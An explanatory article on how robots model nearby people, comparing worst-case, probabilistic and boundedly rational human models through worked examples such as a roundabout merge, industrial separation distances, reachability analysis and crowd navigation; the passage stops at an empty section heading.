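# How robots model people: worst-case, probabilistic and boundedly rational assumptions in human-robot interaction

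## What a robot has to assume about people

Human-robot interaction is the study and design of robots that work near or with people, such as driverless cars among human drivers, drones in occupied rooms, and mechanical arms that hand over parts. Whether such a robot's plan turns out well depends on what the people nearby do next, so the robot needs a human model, which is an assumption about what a person will or could do in a given situation. Engineers have built three broad kinds. A worst-case model allows every physically possible action, and the robot plans against the most harmful one. A purely probabilistic model forecasts a person's motion as a set of likelihoods, without representing how the person reasons about the robot and responds to it. A boundedly rational model assumes the person pursues goals, but with limited time, memory, foresight or information, or with distorted judgement.

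### A merge at a roundabout

A driverless car wants to join a roundabout while a human-driven car comes round towards the entry. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses this case, in which the right move depends heavily on the other driver. As an invented example, suppose the robot car needs 3 seconds to pull in and get up to speed, and the other car is moving at 8 metres per second, about 18 miles per hour. Ignoring the lengths of the cars, how big a gap does the robot need?

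Under a worst-case model, the driver might accelerate as hard as possible. At 3 metres per second squared, the car would cover 37.5 metres in those 3 seconds, so the robot waits for a gap at least that long. The full calculation, called reachability analysis, also accounts for the robot's own evasive moves. In one of Tian and colleagues' simulations, a robot car guarding against everything the driver could do abandoned its merge, although the simulated driver tended to cooperate.

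A purely probabilistic model might instead predict that the driver will most likely hold a steady speed. The robot then needs a gap of 24 metres, plus a margin for drivers who speed up. The margin depends on how much risk the designer accepts. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, set the limit at a 1% chance of collision for a small drone flying around a walking person. In heavy traffic, a long enough gap may never come, and a robot that expects nobody to make room for it stays put. Roboticists call this the "frozen robot" problem. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, described the same problem in cars that treat people as obstacles to avoid, which get stuck at four-way stops or never get to merge on a highway.

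With a boundedly rational model, the robot can expect the driver to see it pulling in and slow down, because the driver also wants to avoid a crash. Gentle braking at 1.5 metres per second squared cuts the gap the robot needs to about 17 metres, or about 19 metres if the driver takes half a second to notice. So at a gap of 20 metres this robot goes, while the other two wait. It is also the only one of the three in danger if the driver is looking at a phone, because a car that holds its speed arrives half a second before the robot is clear.

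Merging remains hard for at least some current driving software, and caution evidently does not guarantee safety. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe through 40 simulated roundabout merges, three times each. The car behaved more cautiously than the testers' normal range before the conflict with the other car in 78% of runs, but it collided in 6.7%. The testers gave the software exact positions, so faulty sensing cannot explain these results. But they treated the system as a black box, so we cannot tell how much of the caution or how many of the collisions came from its model of people. Autoware may well lag behind commercial systems, too.

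### State, action, policy and reward

Four terms recur in all of this work. The *state* is what the planner keeps track of at a given moment, which here means the positions, headings and speeds of the two cars. An *action* is what the driver or the robot does next, such as braking or steering. A *policy* is a rule that links states to actions. A person's policy usually gives a probability for each action in each state, since nobody can say for certain what a driver will do. The *reward* is a number that scores how well things are going for one party, and a rational agent tries to collect as much of it as possible over time.

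Tian and colleagues built a driver's reward from five terms: reaching the speed limit, moving smoothly, staying near the intended path, getting closer to the destination and avoiding a collision. They set the weights by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from recorded behaviour the rewards that would explain it.

The driver and the robot each have their own reward, which depends on what both of them do, so the merge is a game in the mathematical sense. Dragan gives three reasons not to model the driver as solving this game perfectly. The computation is intractable. Where the two rewards differ, the game has many equilibria (stable pairs of strategies), and the robot would not know which one the driver had in mind. People also do not make everyday decisions by solving games.

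### Bounded rationality

Dragan's last objection goes back at least to 1955, when the economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, set out to replace the "global rationality" of economic theory with a model of choice that fits the information and computing power people actually have. In *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) listed what the classical theory requires of people: knowledge of every alternative and its consequences, settled preferences about those consequences, and a single consistent scale for comparing them. He saw no evidence that people meet these requirements when a choice is at all complex.

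The 1955 paper illustrates the alternative with someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller takes the first that meets this minimum, even though a later buyer might have paid $25,000. Simon called this *satisficing*. The minimum, or aspiration level, changes with experience, rising when good options are easy to find and falling when they are scarce. Satisficing saves a lot of effort in chess, where eight moves by each side in the middle of a game allow roughly 10²⁴ legal continuations. By looking for a clearly won position instead of the best possible move, Simon cut the lines worth examining to fewer than 100 in each of two test positions.

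Simon's "classical" rules of choice include the max-min rule and the probabilistic rule. Under the max-min rule, the chooser assumes that every option will lead to its worst possible outcome, and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under the probabilistic rule, the chooser picks the option with the best average outcome. A robot with a worst-case model uses the max-min rule, and robots with probabilistic models often use something like the probabilistic rule, usually with a cap on risk. Simon thought both rules were too demanding to describe how people choose. A robot can still use either rule for its own decisions while modelling the driver as a satisficer.

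Robotics has mostly borrowed Simon's limits on rationality but not his search procedure. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, cite Simon for their model of a person who helps a robot carry a table and judges the robot's intentions only from its last few moves. Dragan describes people who take a mug from a robot in whatever grip is comfortable at that instant, then have to twist an arm to put it on a shelf. In *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026), the limit is on how many rounds of "they think that I think" a person works through. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) places the limit in how people weigh risk, and recommends modelling drivers with prospect theory, in which people give small probabilities too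 much weight.

### The noisy-rational formula

The most common way to put imperfect choice into a robot is a single line of mathematics, the noisy-rational or Boltzmann model:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × reward)

Each action gets a weight that grows exponentially with its reward, and dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights turns them into probabilities. The rationality coefficient, β, sets how strongly the person favours better actions. Take two actions whose rewards differ by 1. The probability of the better one is then 1 / (1 + exp(−β)):

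| β | Better action | Worse action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 5 | 99% | 1% |

At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows without limit their choices approach those of a perfect optimiser. At any finite β they still have some chance of picking the worse action. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so whether β = 5 describes a highly consistent driver depends on the units of the reward.

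Simon would probably not have accepted this as bounded rationality, although *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) offers a justification that draws on work by Ortega and Braun. If someone starts out indifferent between the options and can put only limited effort into finding out which is better, their best policy is the noisy-rational formula, with β standing for the amount of effort available. In his 1978 lecture, Simon complained that the economist George Stigler "poured the search theory back into the old bottle" by assuming that people search exactly as long as searching is worthwhile, a calculation that may be harder than the original choice. The 2018 paper's argument likewise assumes that people optimise, subject to a limit on how much they can think. It also predicts different behaviour from Simon's account. His house seller takes the first acceptable offer,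 whereas a noisy-rational seller might choose any of the offers, with higher ones more likely.

According to *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024), the mismatch between the formula and real behaviour holds back human-robot interaction, especially collaboration. Fisac and colleagues respond by reinterpreting β as a measure of how well the robot's model explains the person's behaviour. A pedestrian who swerves for no reason the robot can detect may be behaving sensibly, in which case the low β reflects a gap in the model.

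### Three questions that separate the models

Most boundedly rational models are also probabilistic, so the names of the three kinds don't show clearly how they differ. The more useful distinctions are which actions a model treats as possible, whether the person in it responds to the robot, and whether it explains why people act.

| Human model | Which actions are possible? | Does the person respond to the robot? | Does it explain why people act? |
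|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Every physically possible action, however unlikely | Perhaps, but the robot cannot count on a helpful response | No |
| Purely probabilistic | Often all of them, each with a likelihood | No | Sometimes in part, through a goal such as reaching a doorway |
| Boundedly rational | Often all of them, with likelihoods that depend on goals and limits | Usually | Yes, by goals and limits |

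The noisy-rational formula gives every action some probability, so it can allow for all the same driver actions as a worst-case model. The two models differ in how they treat unlikely actions. Suppose a crash is certain if the robot pulls out and the driver keeps going, and the formula gives a 0.7% probability that the driver keeps going (the unrounded figure for the worse action at β = 5). A robot that accepts up to a 1% risk of a crash will pull out, while a robot using the worst-case model will wait.

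The reasons people act can matter even when a robot only has to predict what they will do. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, the Autoware car had a green light to turn left but slowed down and then stopped, blocking traffic at the intersection. Its software had predicted that a car on the crossing road would continue at its current speed. That car's driver had a reason to stop, a red light, but the prediction module did not account for traffic lights.

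The noisy-rational formula can model people who respond to the robot or people who don't, depending on what the reward includes. In Fisac and colleagues' drone example, the reward covers only the person's own position and movement, on the basis that people like to reach their destination by a short route. The researchers explicitly assume that the person does not react to the drone. They consider this reasonable for a light drone that should stay out of people's way, and add that the drone may still benefit if people do step aside. Tian and colleagues use the same exponential form but include the robot car's planned path in the driver's reward, so a change of plan changes the prediction. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) describes how a planner can use such a model to choose the robot's actions for the reactions they will produce, for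 instance by merging in front of a driver to slow them down.

The difference is large at the roundabout. Suppose braking lowers the driver's reward by 1 unit, through lost time and comfort, and β = 1. A forecast that leaves the robot out gives a 27% chance of braking, whatever the robot does. A forecast that includes the robot's plan also subtracts 5 units from the reward for driving on into the robot's path. The chance of braking is still 27% if the robot waits, but it rises to 98% if the robot pulls in, because braking is then the better action by 4 units. The driver still carries on in 1.8% of cases, which exceeds a 1% limit on collisions. With β = 2, that figure drops to 0.03%, and the robot can pull in.

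## The worst-case view: guard against anything a person could do

The argument for a worst-case model is that people can act in ways engineers don't predict. *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (Christie and Losey, 2025) gives the example of a drone flying near a worker. The drone turns left because it expects the worker to stop, but the worker keeps walking, and the turn puts both in danger. A safety guarantee that depends on a prediction of behaviour no longer holds if the prediction is wrong. If the drone had planned for the most harmful move the worker could make, it would have been safe whatever the worker did.

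Rare behaviour also matters out of proportion to how often it happens, because people often get hurt when they do something unusual, such as tripping or turning back for a dropped tool. If a robot passes people 1,000 times a day and its forecast covers 99.9% of what they do, it will still meet, on average, one action a day that the forecast left out. Most of these will be harmless, but collecting more data is a slow way to cover the rest, since recordings contain few examples of rare actions.

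Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, add a newer reason for worst-case assumptions. Robots increasingly run on large learned models, which nobody can certify by inspection. Weekly and Bayen therefore want a separate safety layer underneath, with guarantees that hold whatever the model does. To build one, a designer needs to know how fast people can move, but not where they are going or why.

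### A stopping distance that allows for the person

A robot is moving in a straight line towards a person at 1 metre per second (m/s). It needs 0.5 seconds to react and another 0.5 seconds to brake evenly to a stop. The person may walk straight towards it at up to 1.6 m/s. How far apart must they be when the robot starts reacting for it to stop before they touch?

| Distance covered | Person may approach at 1.6 m/s | Robot knows the person will stand still |
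|---|---|---|
| By the person, in 1 second | 1.60 m | 0 m |
| By the robot while reacting | 0.50 m | 0.50 m |
| By the robot while braking | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| Total | 2.35 m | 0.75 m |

Allowing for the person more than triples the distance the robot needs. The robot can get closer if it slows down first. With the same brakes, a robot moving at v metres per second needs 0.8 + 1.3v + 0.25v² metres. At 0.5 m/s it needs about 1.5 metres, and once the person is within 0.8 metres the robot should not be moving.

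### The industrial separation rule

Factories use much the same calculation. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the current edition of the international safety standard for industrial robot cells (ISO 10218-2), has a mandatory annex on the distance a robot must keep from people. Engineers call the technique speed and separation monitoring. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), the 2011 edition only listed it. A 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, supplied the details, and ISO has moved most of it into the 2025 edition.

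The specification's formula adds together the three distances in the table, an allowance for how far a hand can intrude before the sensors detect it, and two margins for errors in locating the person and the robot (*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace*, 2026). *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) works through a case with the same speeds and brakes as above but a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. With 0.33 metres for the extra terms, the robot has to keep 1.90 metres away. The slower-reacting robot in the table would need 2.68 metres with the same extra terms.

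The 1.6 m/s figure is the walking speed set by a related standard, ISO 13855, which also sets 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm (*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, 2026). Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) also use 1.6 m/s when they implement the separation rule in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* assumes that people in its robot arm's small workspace move at no more than 0.8 m/s, so the arm keeps only about 0.35 metres away. At 1.6 m/s, it would need about 0.53 metres.

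None of these speeds is strictly the worst case, since people can run. The robot in the table would need 4.75 metres against someone running at 4 m/s. ISO restricts the standard to workplaces that exclude the public and have working adults as operators. Assuming a walking pace is more reasonable there than in a shop or a school, but it is still a guess about how people will behave.

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a laser scanner monitors two zones around the robot. The robot runs at full speed while the outer zone is clear, slows steadily as someone crosses it, and stops when they enter the inner zone. Other controllers calculate a speed limit directly from the distance between the robot and the person. With the values Parma and colleagues chose (a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 metres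 per second squared and a minimum gap of 0.25 metres), the arm can approach at about 1.4 m/s when the person is 2 metres away, 0.56 m/s at 1 metre and almost zero at half a metre.

### Reachability analysis

A separation rule is enough when the robot's only safe response is to stop. A car or a drone can also swerve, speed up or back away, and the best choice depends on what the other party does next. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis handles these cases by working backwards from the collision. Tian and colleagues describe the method for cars, and it applies in the same way to the robot and the person on the line.

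The worst-case analysis starts with the set of states that count as collisions. A function ℓ(x) measures how far state x is from a collision, and the collision set is every x with ℓ(x) ≤ 0. On the line, ℓ can be the gap. Only contact with a moving robot counts as a collision here, since anyone can walk into a parked one.

The interaction is then treated as a zero-sum game, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. The robot chooses its actions to keep ℓ as large as possible, while the person chooses theirs to make it as small as possible. Treating the person as an opponent who looks for the most harmful action is a convenient way to check all their actions at once, and doesn't assume that pedestrians want to be hit.

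The value function, V(x), is the smallest ℓ that occurs within a chosen time horizon if both sides play as well as they can from state x. For the robot on the line, leaving out its reaction time for now, this is

V = d − 0.8v − 0.25v²

where d is the gap and v is the robot's speed. In words, V is the gap that remains after the robot has braked as hard as it can while the person walked straight at it. With 2 metres between them and the robot moving at 1 m/s, V is 0.95 metres.

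Most problems have no such tidy formula. Instead, a computer starts from V = ℓ at the end of the horizon and works backwards in small time steps, solving

min{ ∂V/∂τ + H, ℓ − V } = 0

H = max over u_R, min over u_H, of ∇V · f(x, u_H, u_R)

Here τ is time, u_R and u_H are the robot's and the person's actions, and f gives the rate at which the state changes. The product ∇V · f is the rate at which the value V changes as the robot and the person move. On the line, with the robot at 1 m/s, the closing gap lowers V by 2.6 metres every second. Full braking raises V by the same amount, so H is zero and V stays constant. If the robot delays braking, V falls. The ℓ − V term keeps V from rising above ℓ, so that a collision at any point in the horizon counts, even if the robot and the person have separated again by the end.

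The unsafe set (the backward reachable tube) is every state with V ≤ 0. For the robot at 1 m/s, that means a gap of 1.05 metres or less. The gap shrinks by a further 1.3 metres during the half-second reaction time, which gives the 2.35 metres in the table.

A safety monitor can then let the ordinary planner control the robot while V is positive. When V reaches zero, at the edge of the unsafe set, the monitor takes over and applies the robot action that achieves the maximum in H. On the line this action is full braking, while for a car it might be a swerve.

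An older approach, forward reachability, calculates everywhere the person could get to and keeps the robot out of that whole area. In 2 seconds, someone walking at 1.6 m/s could be anywhere within 3.2 metres of where they started. Backward reachability usually rules out less, because it accounts for the robot's ability to respond as the person moves.

### What the guarantee assumes

The safety guarantee holds only if people move within the limits the designer assumed. Suppose the person on the line jogs at 3 m/s, but the robot is designed for walking speed and starts reacting at 2.35 metres. They collide while the robot is still moving at about 0.8 m/s.

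The model of the robot must also be accurate. If a heavy load doubled the braking time to 1 second, the safe distance would grow from 2.35 to 3.4 metres. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* says that heat, payload, floor surface and wear, among other things, change how a robot stops. With the figures in its example, a robot 2.0 metres from a person has 10 centimetres to spare, but is about 86 centimetres too close once the conditions at the time are included. Walking robots are even harder to model. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a humanoid's stopping time depends on how it balances and where it is in its stride, so engineers can only use the longest time they have measured.

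Tian and colleagues also assume that the robot can sense both parties accurately at all times. An error of 20 centimetres in the measured gap can leave the robot 20 centimetres too close, which is why the industrial formula includes margins for sensing error. A person the robot cannot see is a bigger problem. Someone who steps out from behind a shelf 1.5 metres ahead is already too close for a robot moving at 1 m/s, and the guarantee holds only if the robot starts outside the unsafe set. To keep the guarantee, the robot has to slow down before it reaches the shelf.

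### Solving the game fast enough

To solve the equation, a computer stores V at every point of a grid with one dimension for each state variable. With 31 points per variable, the grid has about 920,000 points for four variables and almost 890 million for six. Two cars have eight variables, because each has two position coordinates, a heading and a speed. Tian and colleagues reduce the number of variables by describing one car relative to the other.

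Weekly and Bayen say a solution has typically taken minutes to hours to compute. Engineers therefore computed the unsafe set once, in advance, and the robot looked up the answer as it moved. The lookup table goes out of date as soon as the obstacles, the robot's handling or the limits on the other party change.

Their new solver runs on a graphics processor and is fast enough to recompute the unsafe set while the robot moves. On a workstation, it solves a standard chase problem with three variables 112 times a second and one with four variables 61 times a second. A smaller computer that a robot could carry solves the three-variable problem 66 times a second on a coarser grid. In a higher-precision mode, the size of the unsafe set was within 0.04% of a reference solution. But these tests used benchmark problems and simulations, with no people involved, and the solver handles at most four variables.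 The main benefit for a robot near people would be that it could revise its limits on what a person might do as the situation changes.

### Letting the designer bound the adversary

Christie and Losey avoid the grid altogether. Their robot looks for the plan whose worst outcome is least bad:

min over u, max over w, of J(x, u, w)

J is the robot's total cost, u is its sequence of actions and w is the person's. The robot now minimises and the person maximises, because J measures harm, whereas ℓ measured safety. The robot commits to a whole plan before the person responds, although it recomputes the plan at every time step.

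In 2025, Christie and Losey described the goal as a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans that neither side would want to change alone, and assumed that one existed. In the 2026 journal version, they acknowledge that realistic problems may not have one. They plan instead for the less favourable case, in which the person sees the robot's plan and then picks the most harmful response.

The method, Monte Carlo linear-quadratic games, has two stages. The first stage replaces the original problem with a simpler one, in which motion follows linear equations and objectives are quadratic. This simpler problem can be solved quickly and exactly, and its solution serves as a first guess. The second stage improves the guess by random search on the original problem. An inner loop makes small random changes to the person's actions and keeps those that hurt the robot more, while an outer loop changes the robot's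 actions and keeps those that reduce the damage. Both loops occasionally accept a change for the worse to avoid getting stuck. Because the search has limited time, it can miss the most harmful action, so the robot lacks the guarantee that a full reachability solution provides.

A designer can also have the robot predict what the person will do and plan for the worst action within a distance λ of that prediction. As λ shrinks to zero, the robot relies entirely on its prediction, and when λ is very large, it guards against anything the person could do. In simulations with up to ten people, raising λ led to fewer collisions and longer routes. Choosing λ well requires knowing how far people stray from the prediction, and worst-case models were supposed to remove the need for that knowledge.

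In simulated driving, the new method planned in real time, whereas an exact solution took more than an hour. It also minimized the objective better and faster than two existing linear-quadratic approximations, both on the driving problem and on one with two robot arms and 26 variables. The simulated people were noisily rational, with a rationality coefficient of 7.5, and pursued their own goals, so the tests did not include a real adversary.

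Christie and Losey then tested a small drone with 24 people, who walked around a room collecting blocks for a Lego tower while the drone circled. Each person spent five minutes with the new method and five with an older one, iterative linear-quadratic games. The new method led to significantly fewer "collisions", defined as the drone coming within half a metre of the person. People also rated it as safer and more attentive. The drone completed slightly more circuits with the new method, but that difference was not statistically significant. The researchers call the design between-subjects even though everyone used both methods, and it is unclear whether their analysis accounted for repeated measurements of the same person. Both drones planned by solving a game against the person, so the study supports the new way of solving such games but doesn't show how worst-case planning compares with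 using a good forecast.

### A safety filter for racing drivers

The same mathematics can guard against mistakes by the person at the controls. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety filter, a monitor meant to keep people driving a simulated racing car from leaving the track or touching another car. Because the filter can override the driver, it does not have to predict what they will do. It only has to make sure that a safe action will still be available a moment later.

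Grid methods can typically handle six variables at most, but this filter uses 133, including speed, tyre slip and the distance to the edges of the track. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to estimate the value function, which took more than three weeks. The network may be wrong in situations it rarely met in training, so the evidence for this filter comes from tests rather than a proof.

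They compared two ways of using the estimate. A last-resort filter waits until V reaches zero and then takes over completely. A smoother filter steps in earlier and picks the action closest to the driver's own that satisfies

Q(x, u) ≥ γ V(x)

where Q is the value of taking action u in state x and γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. If γ is 0.9, for example, the value can fall by at most a tenth in one step.

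In the study, 83 people drove a virtual Silverstone circuit, 29 with the smoother filter, 29 with the last-resort filter and 25 with neither. Everyone drove unassisted for 5 minutes, then for 10 minutes with their group's filter, if any, and then unassisted for another 5. The researchers balanced the groups for driving experience. They told all three groups that AI might assist them in the middle session, in case expecting help changed how people drove.

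With the smoother filter, failures fell almost to zero, significantly below the rate for unassisted drivers. The two filters did not differ significantly on safety, but drivers felt more in control and more satisfied with the smoother one. It was active for 30.3% of the session, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter, but its average correction was about 40% smaller. Drivers evidently preferred frequent small corrections to occasional large ones. The rig did not move, so sudden corrections might bother people even more in a real car.

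### Does the robot give way too often?

Tian and colleagues object that worst-case monitors maintain safety but intervene so much that the robot struggles to make progress. The usual reply is that the monitor acts only at the edge of the unsafe set and doesn't limit how efficient or assertive the planner can be elsewhere. The racing study gives this some support, since the last-resort filter did not intervene for about 80% of the session, even with people driving at the limit.

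The reply is much weaker when the robot has to work inside the unsafe set, as in the roundabout merge or when working beside someone. Suppose the robot from the stopping example has to come within 1.5 metres of a person at a workbench. It must slow to about 0.5 m/s each time, even if the person never takes a step. With a guarantee that the person would stay put, it could keep going at full speed.

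Parma and colleagues found a much larger loss of productivity when they simulated a robot arm working alongside recorded human movements for 15,000 seconds, a little over four hours. The arm completed 41 laps of its task under the standard separation rule and 994 under an alternative controller. The alternative used the person's measured acceleration to predict how close they would come while the arm stopped, instead of assuming a steady approach at 1.6 m/s. But it could also steer the arm around the person, often well off course, while the standard rule could only slow the arm along a fixed path. Some of the difference therefore comes from the freedom to move aside, and the experiment does not show how much.

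Planners can avoid some of the monitor's interventions by choosing routes that are unlikely to trigger it, but in some tasks no such route exists. When Oh and colleagues trained their filter for car racing, they chose not to treat the other car as an adversary. A hostile driver can always swerve into a car alongside, so a filter that guarded against this would never allow overtaking. The researchers accept that their filter cannot guarantee that cars won't collide, and their study found no significant reduction in such collisions.

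## The probabilistic view: forecast what people are likely to do

People seldom do the most harmful thing they could, so a robot that plans for it gives up a lot of useful movement for a small gain in safety. *Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications* (Yusuf, Nasir and Khan, 2026) draws three circles around a factory worker: the space the job takes up, the reach of fully stretched arms, and the area the worker would cover by falling over. A robot that always stays outside the largest circle is safest, but it has little room to work. To come closer sensibly, it needs some idea of how likely the worker is to fall or reach out suddenly.

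Designers can estimate those likelihoods from recordings of people. If a designer accepts a 1% chance of collision, others can check that figure against data and dispute it, whereas a worst-case model built around walking speed doesn't require the designer to state how often people run.

### What a 1% limit means

A planner can use a forecast by solving a problem of this form:

minimise J(plan), subject to P(collision) ≤ δ

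J is the cost of the plan, such as travel time, and δ is the highest collision probability the designer will accept. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, explain that this problem is generally intractable because nobody knows the true probabilities, and even with them, adding up the risk over every path people might take would need too much computing. Planners therefore approximate. A simple way is to draw 1,000 possible futures from the forecast and reject any plan that leads to a collision in more than 10 of them.

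The limit also needs a stated period. Suppose a path has 20 steps and the planner allows a 1% risk at each. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one collision is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

To keep the total risk over a 20-step path to 1%, the risk at each step must be only about 0.05%. In practice the steps are rarely independent. With a 1% risk at each step, the total reaches 20% if a different 1% of possible futures goes wrong each time, but it may stay close to 1% if the only danger is that the person hasn't noticed the robot, because the same few cases then cause the risk at every step. Even 1% per encounter is a lot for a busy robot, since one that passes 1,000 people a day with that risk each time would hit about ten of them.

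### Working out where someone is going

A robot can forecast where a person will walk by inferring their goal and then simulating a noisily rational walker heading towards it. Suppose someone is crossing a lobby with two doors, and a step towards the door they want is worth 1 unit more to them than a step towards the other. With β = 1, they step towards the door they want 73% of the time. If the robot starts with even odds, each step towards the left door multiplies the odds on that door by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7. After three such steps, the robot gives the left door a 95% chance.

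The robot then predicts the person's path one step at a time. The probability that the next step goes left is about 71% (95% of 73% plus 5% of 27%). Repeating the calculation for later steps gives a probability for each place the person could be. Fisac and colleagues' drone forecasts a walking person's movement in much the same way.

The goals can come from data. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) divided the floor of a university cafeteria where a robot operated into a grid, measured where people lingered and grouped the busy cells into hot spots, most of them around the edge where the food was. Trautman also measured how often people went from one hot spot to another and how long they took. The forecast for someone leaving the pizza counter is then a mixture of smooth paths to the likely next stops, with the most weight on the paths that best fit the person's movement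 so far.

These forecasts depend on the list of goals. Someone who turns back for a forgotten wallet is heading for neither door, but the robot may keep predicting for several steps that they will go to one. Confidence-aware prediction deals with this by lowering β when the forecasts start to fail.

### Learning several possible futures

The other main approach is to train a neural network on recorded motion, without a list of goals. Schmerling, Leung and colleagues (2017), in *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction*, had 19 pairs of people drive in a simulator. In each of 1,105 trials, the two drivers had to swap lanes within 135 metres without talking. It was often hard to tell who would go first. When both cars started at 29 m/s (65 mph), the one in the left lane went ahead 38% of the time.

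Averaging the two outcomes would put the cars side by side, which both drivers were trying to avoid. The network instead learns distinct patterns, such as speeding up or braking, and gives each a probability. Within each pattern, it can generate many motions that differ in details such as when the driver lifts off the accelerator.

The forecast covers the next 1.5 seconds and depends partly on what the robot car is about to do. The planner compares 4,096 sequences of robot actions. It tests each one against 16 sampled human responses, then tests the best 32 against 1,024 responses each, for a total of almost 100,000 simulated responses every 0.3 seconds. It picks the sequence with the best average score. Near-collisions carry a large penalty, but the planner has no fixed limit on collision probability.

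Schmerling and colleagues tried the robot car with people in the simulator, but they report only example drives, so the study doesn't show that the car drove better than a simpler design. They also describe the robot as "essentially blind to what it has not seen in the data" and say it would need a separate emergency system.

### The frozen robot problem

Many forecasts of people's movements don't take the robot into account. In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) studied how this affects a robot in a crowd. Once the crowd is complex enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

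Growing uncertainty looks like the obvious cause. A common forecasting method, the Kalman filter, describes uncertainty about a person's position and speed with a matrix Σ. For each step ahead, with no new observation, it replaces Σ with

AΣAᵀ + W

where A carries the position and speed forward and W stands for the random changes people make as they walk. The further ahead the robot looks, the wider the forecast becomes.

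In an invented example, a person is walking down the middle of a corridor towards a robot. The corridor is just wide enough for the robot to pass 1 metre to one side of the person's expected path. It counts as a collision if the person is within half a metre of the robot's line when they meet. The person's sideways speed is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s.

| Time until they meet | Uncertainty in sideways position (standard deviation) | Forecast chance of collision |
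|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.2 m | 0.6% |
| 2 seconds | 0.4 m | 11% |
| 5 seconds | 1.0 m | 24% |

With a 1% limit, the robot rejects any plan to pass the person unless the two are about to meet. In a busy room, the forecast positions soon cover the whole floor.

Some planners avoid this by holding the uncertainty at a low, fixed value, on the grounds that the robot will look again before it gets close. But Trautman and Krause concluded that neither the quality of the individual forecasts nor their uncertainty has much to do with freezing. In Trautman's argument, the robot knows exactly where everyone will walk and treats those paths as fixed, so it has to find a route through the gaps. Each extra person leaves less free floor until no acceptable route remains, and adding uncertainty only makes things worse. For example, three people walking abreast can block a corridor even under a perfect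 forecast, although they would make room for someone coming the other way.

The forecast in this argument is perfect only for a corridor with no robot in it. A forecast that correctly predicted how the three people would react to the robot would show the gap opening. The argument therefore counts against leaving the robot out of the forecast, not against using probabilities. Uncertainty still matters in sparser settings, such as the invented corridor, and *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) names both uncertainty and leaving the robot out of the forecast as causes of freezing.

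Trautman's own solution is also a probability distribution. It treats the robot as one more pedestrian, multiplies everyone's separate forecasts together, and then reduces the weight of any combination of paths in which two parties come too close. For each pair at each moment, the reduction is

1 − a·exp(−d²/2h²)

where d is the distance between them, h sets how much room people leave each other, and a is between 0.9 and 0.99. With a = 0.99, a combination that puts two people in the same spot keeps 1% of its weight. At a distance of h it keeps 40%, and at 3h it keeps 99%. In the most probable combinations everyone shifts a little, and the robot follows its own part of the best one.

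### A robot in a lunchtime crowd

Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested this idea in the cafeteria for about three months. The robot was roughly the size of a human torso, with a tablet for a face and a sun hat, and had to travel 6 metres through the people there for lunch. If it came within 1 metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, an operator stopped it and the run counted as unsafe.

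| Planner | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts people's goals but ignores their response to the robot | 126 | 63% |
| Models cooperation but not multiple goals | 89 | 28% |
| Models cooperation and multiple goals | 108 | 19% |

Modelling cooperation made much more difference than modelling goals in detail. The planner without cooperation often failed because it crept along the walls looking for a clear path, which needed more precise movements than the robot could make. A simpler planner, which moved straight ahead only when the way was clear, was safe by design but couldn't get through crowds denser than about 0.55 people per square metre. At most densities, the best cooperative planner was nearly as quick as a person steering the robot remotely. Above 0.8 people per square metre, where people stood almost shoulder to shoulder, the best cooperative planner and the planner without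 cooperation both failed consistently.

The operator always stayed within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how people moved around it. This was true for every planner, so it is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Trautman and colleagues attempted around 800 runs but collected only 488, including runs with the simpler planner and human drivers. If some planners lost more runs than others, the comparison could be skewed.

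### Setting a margin from past errors

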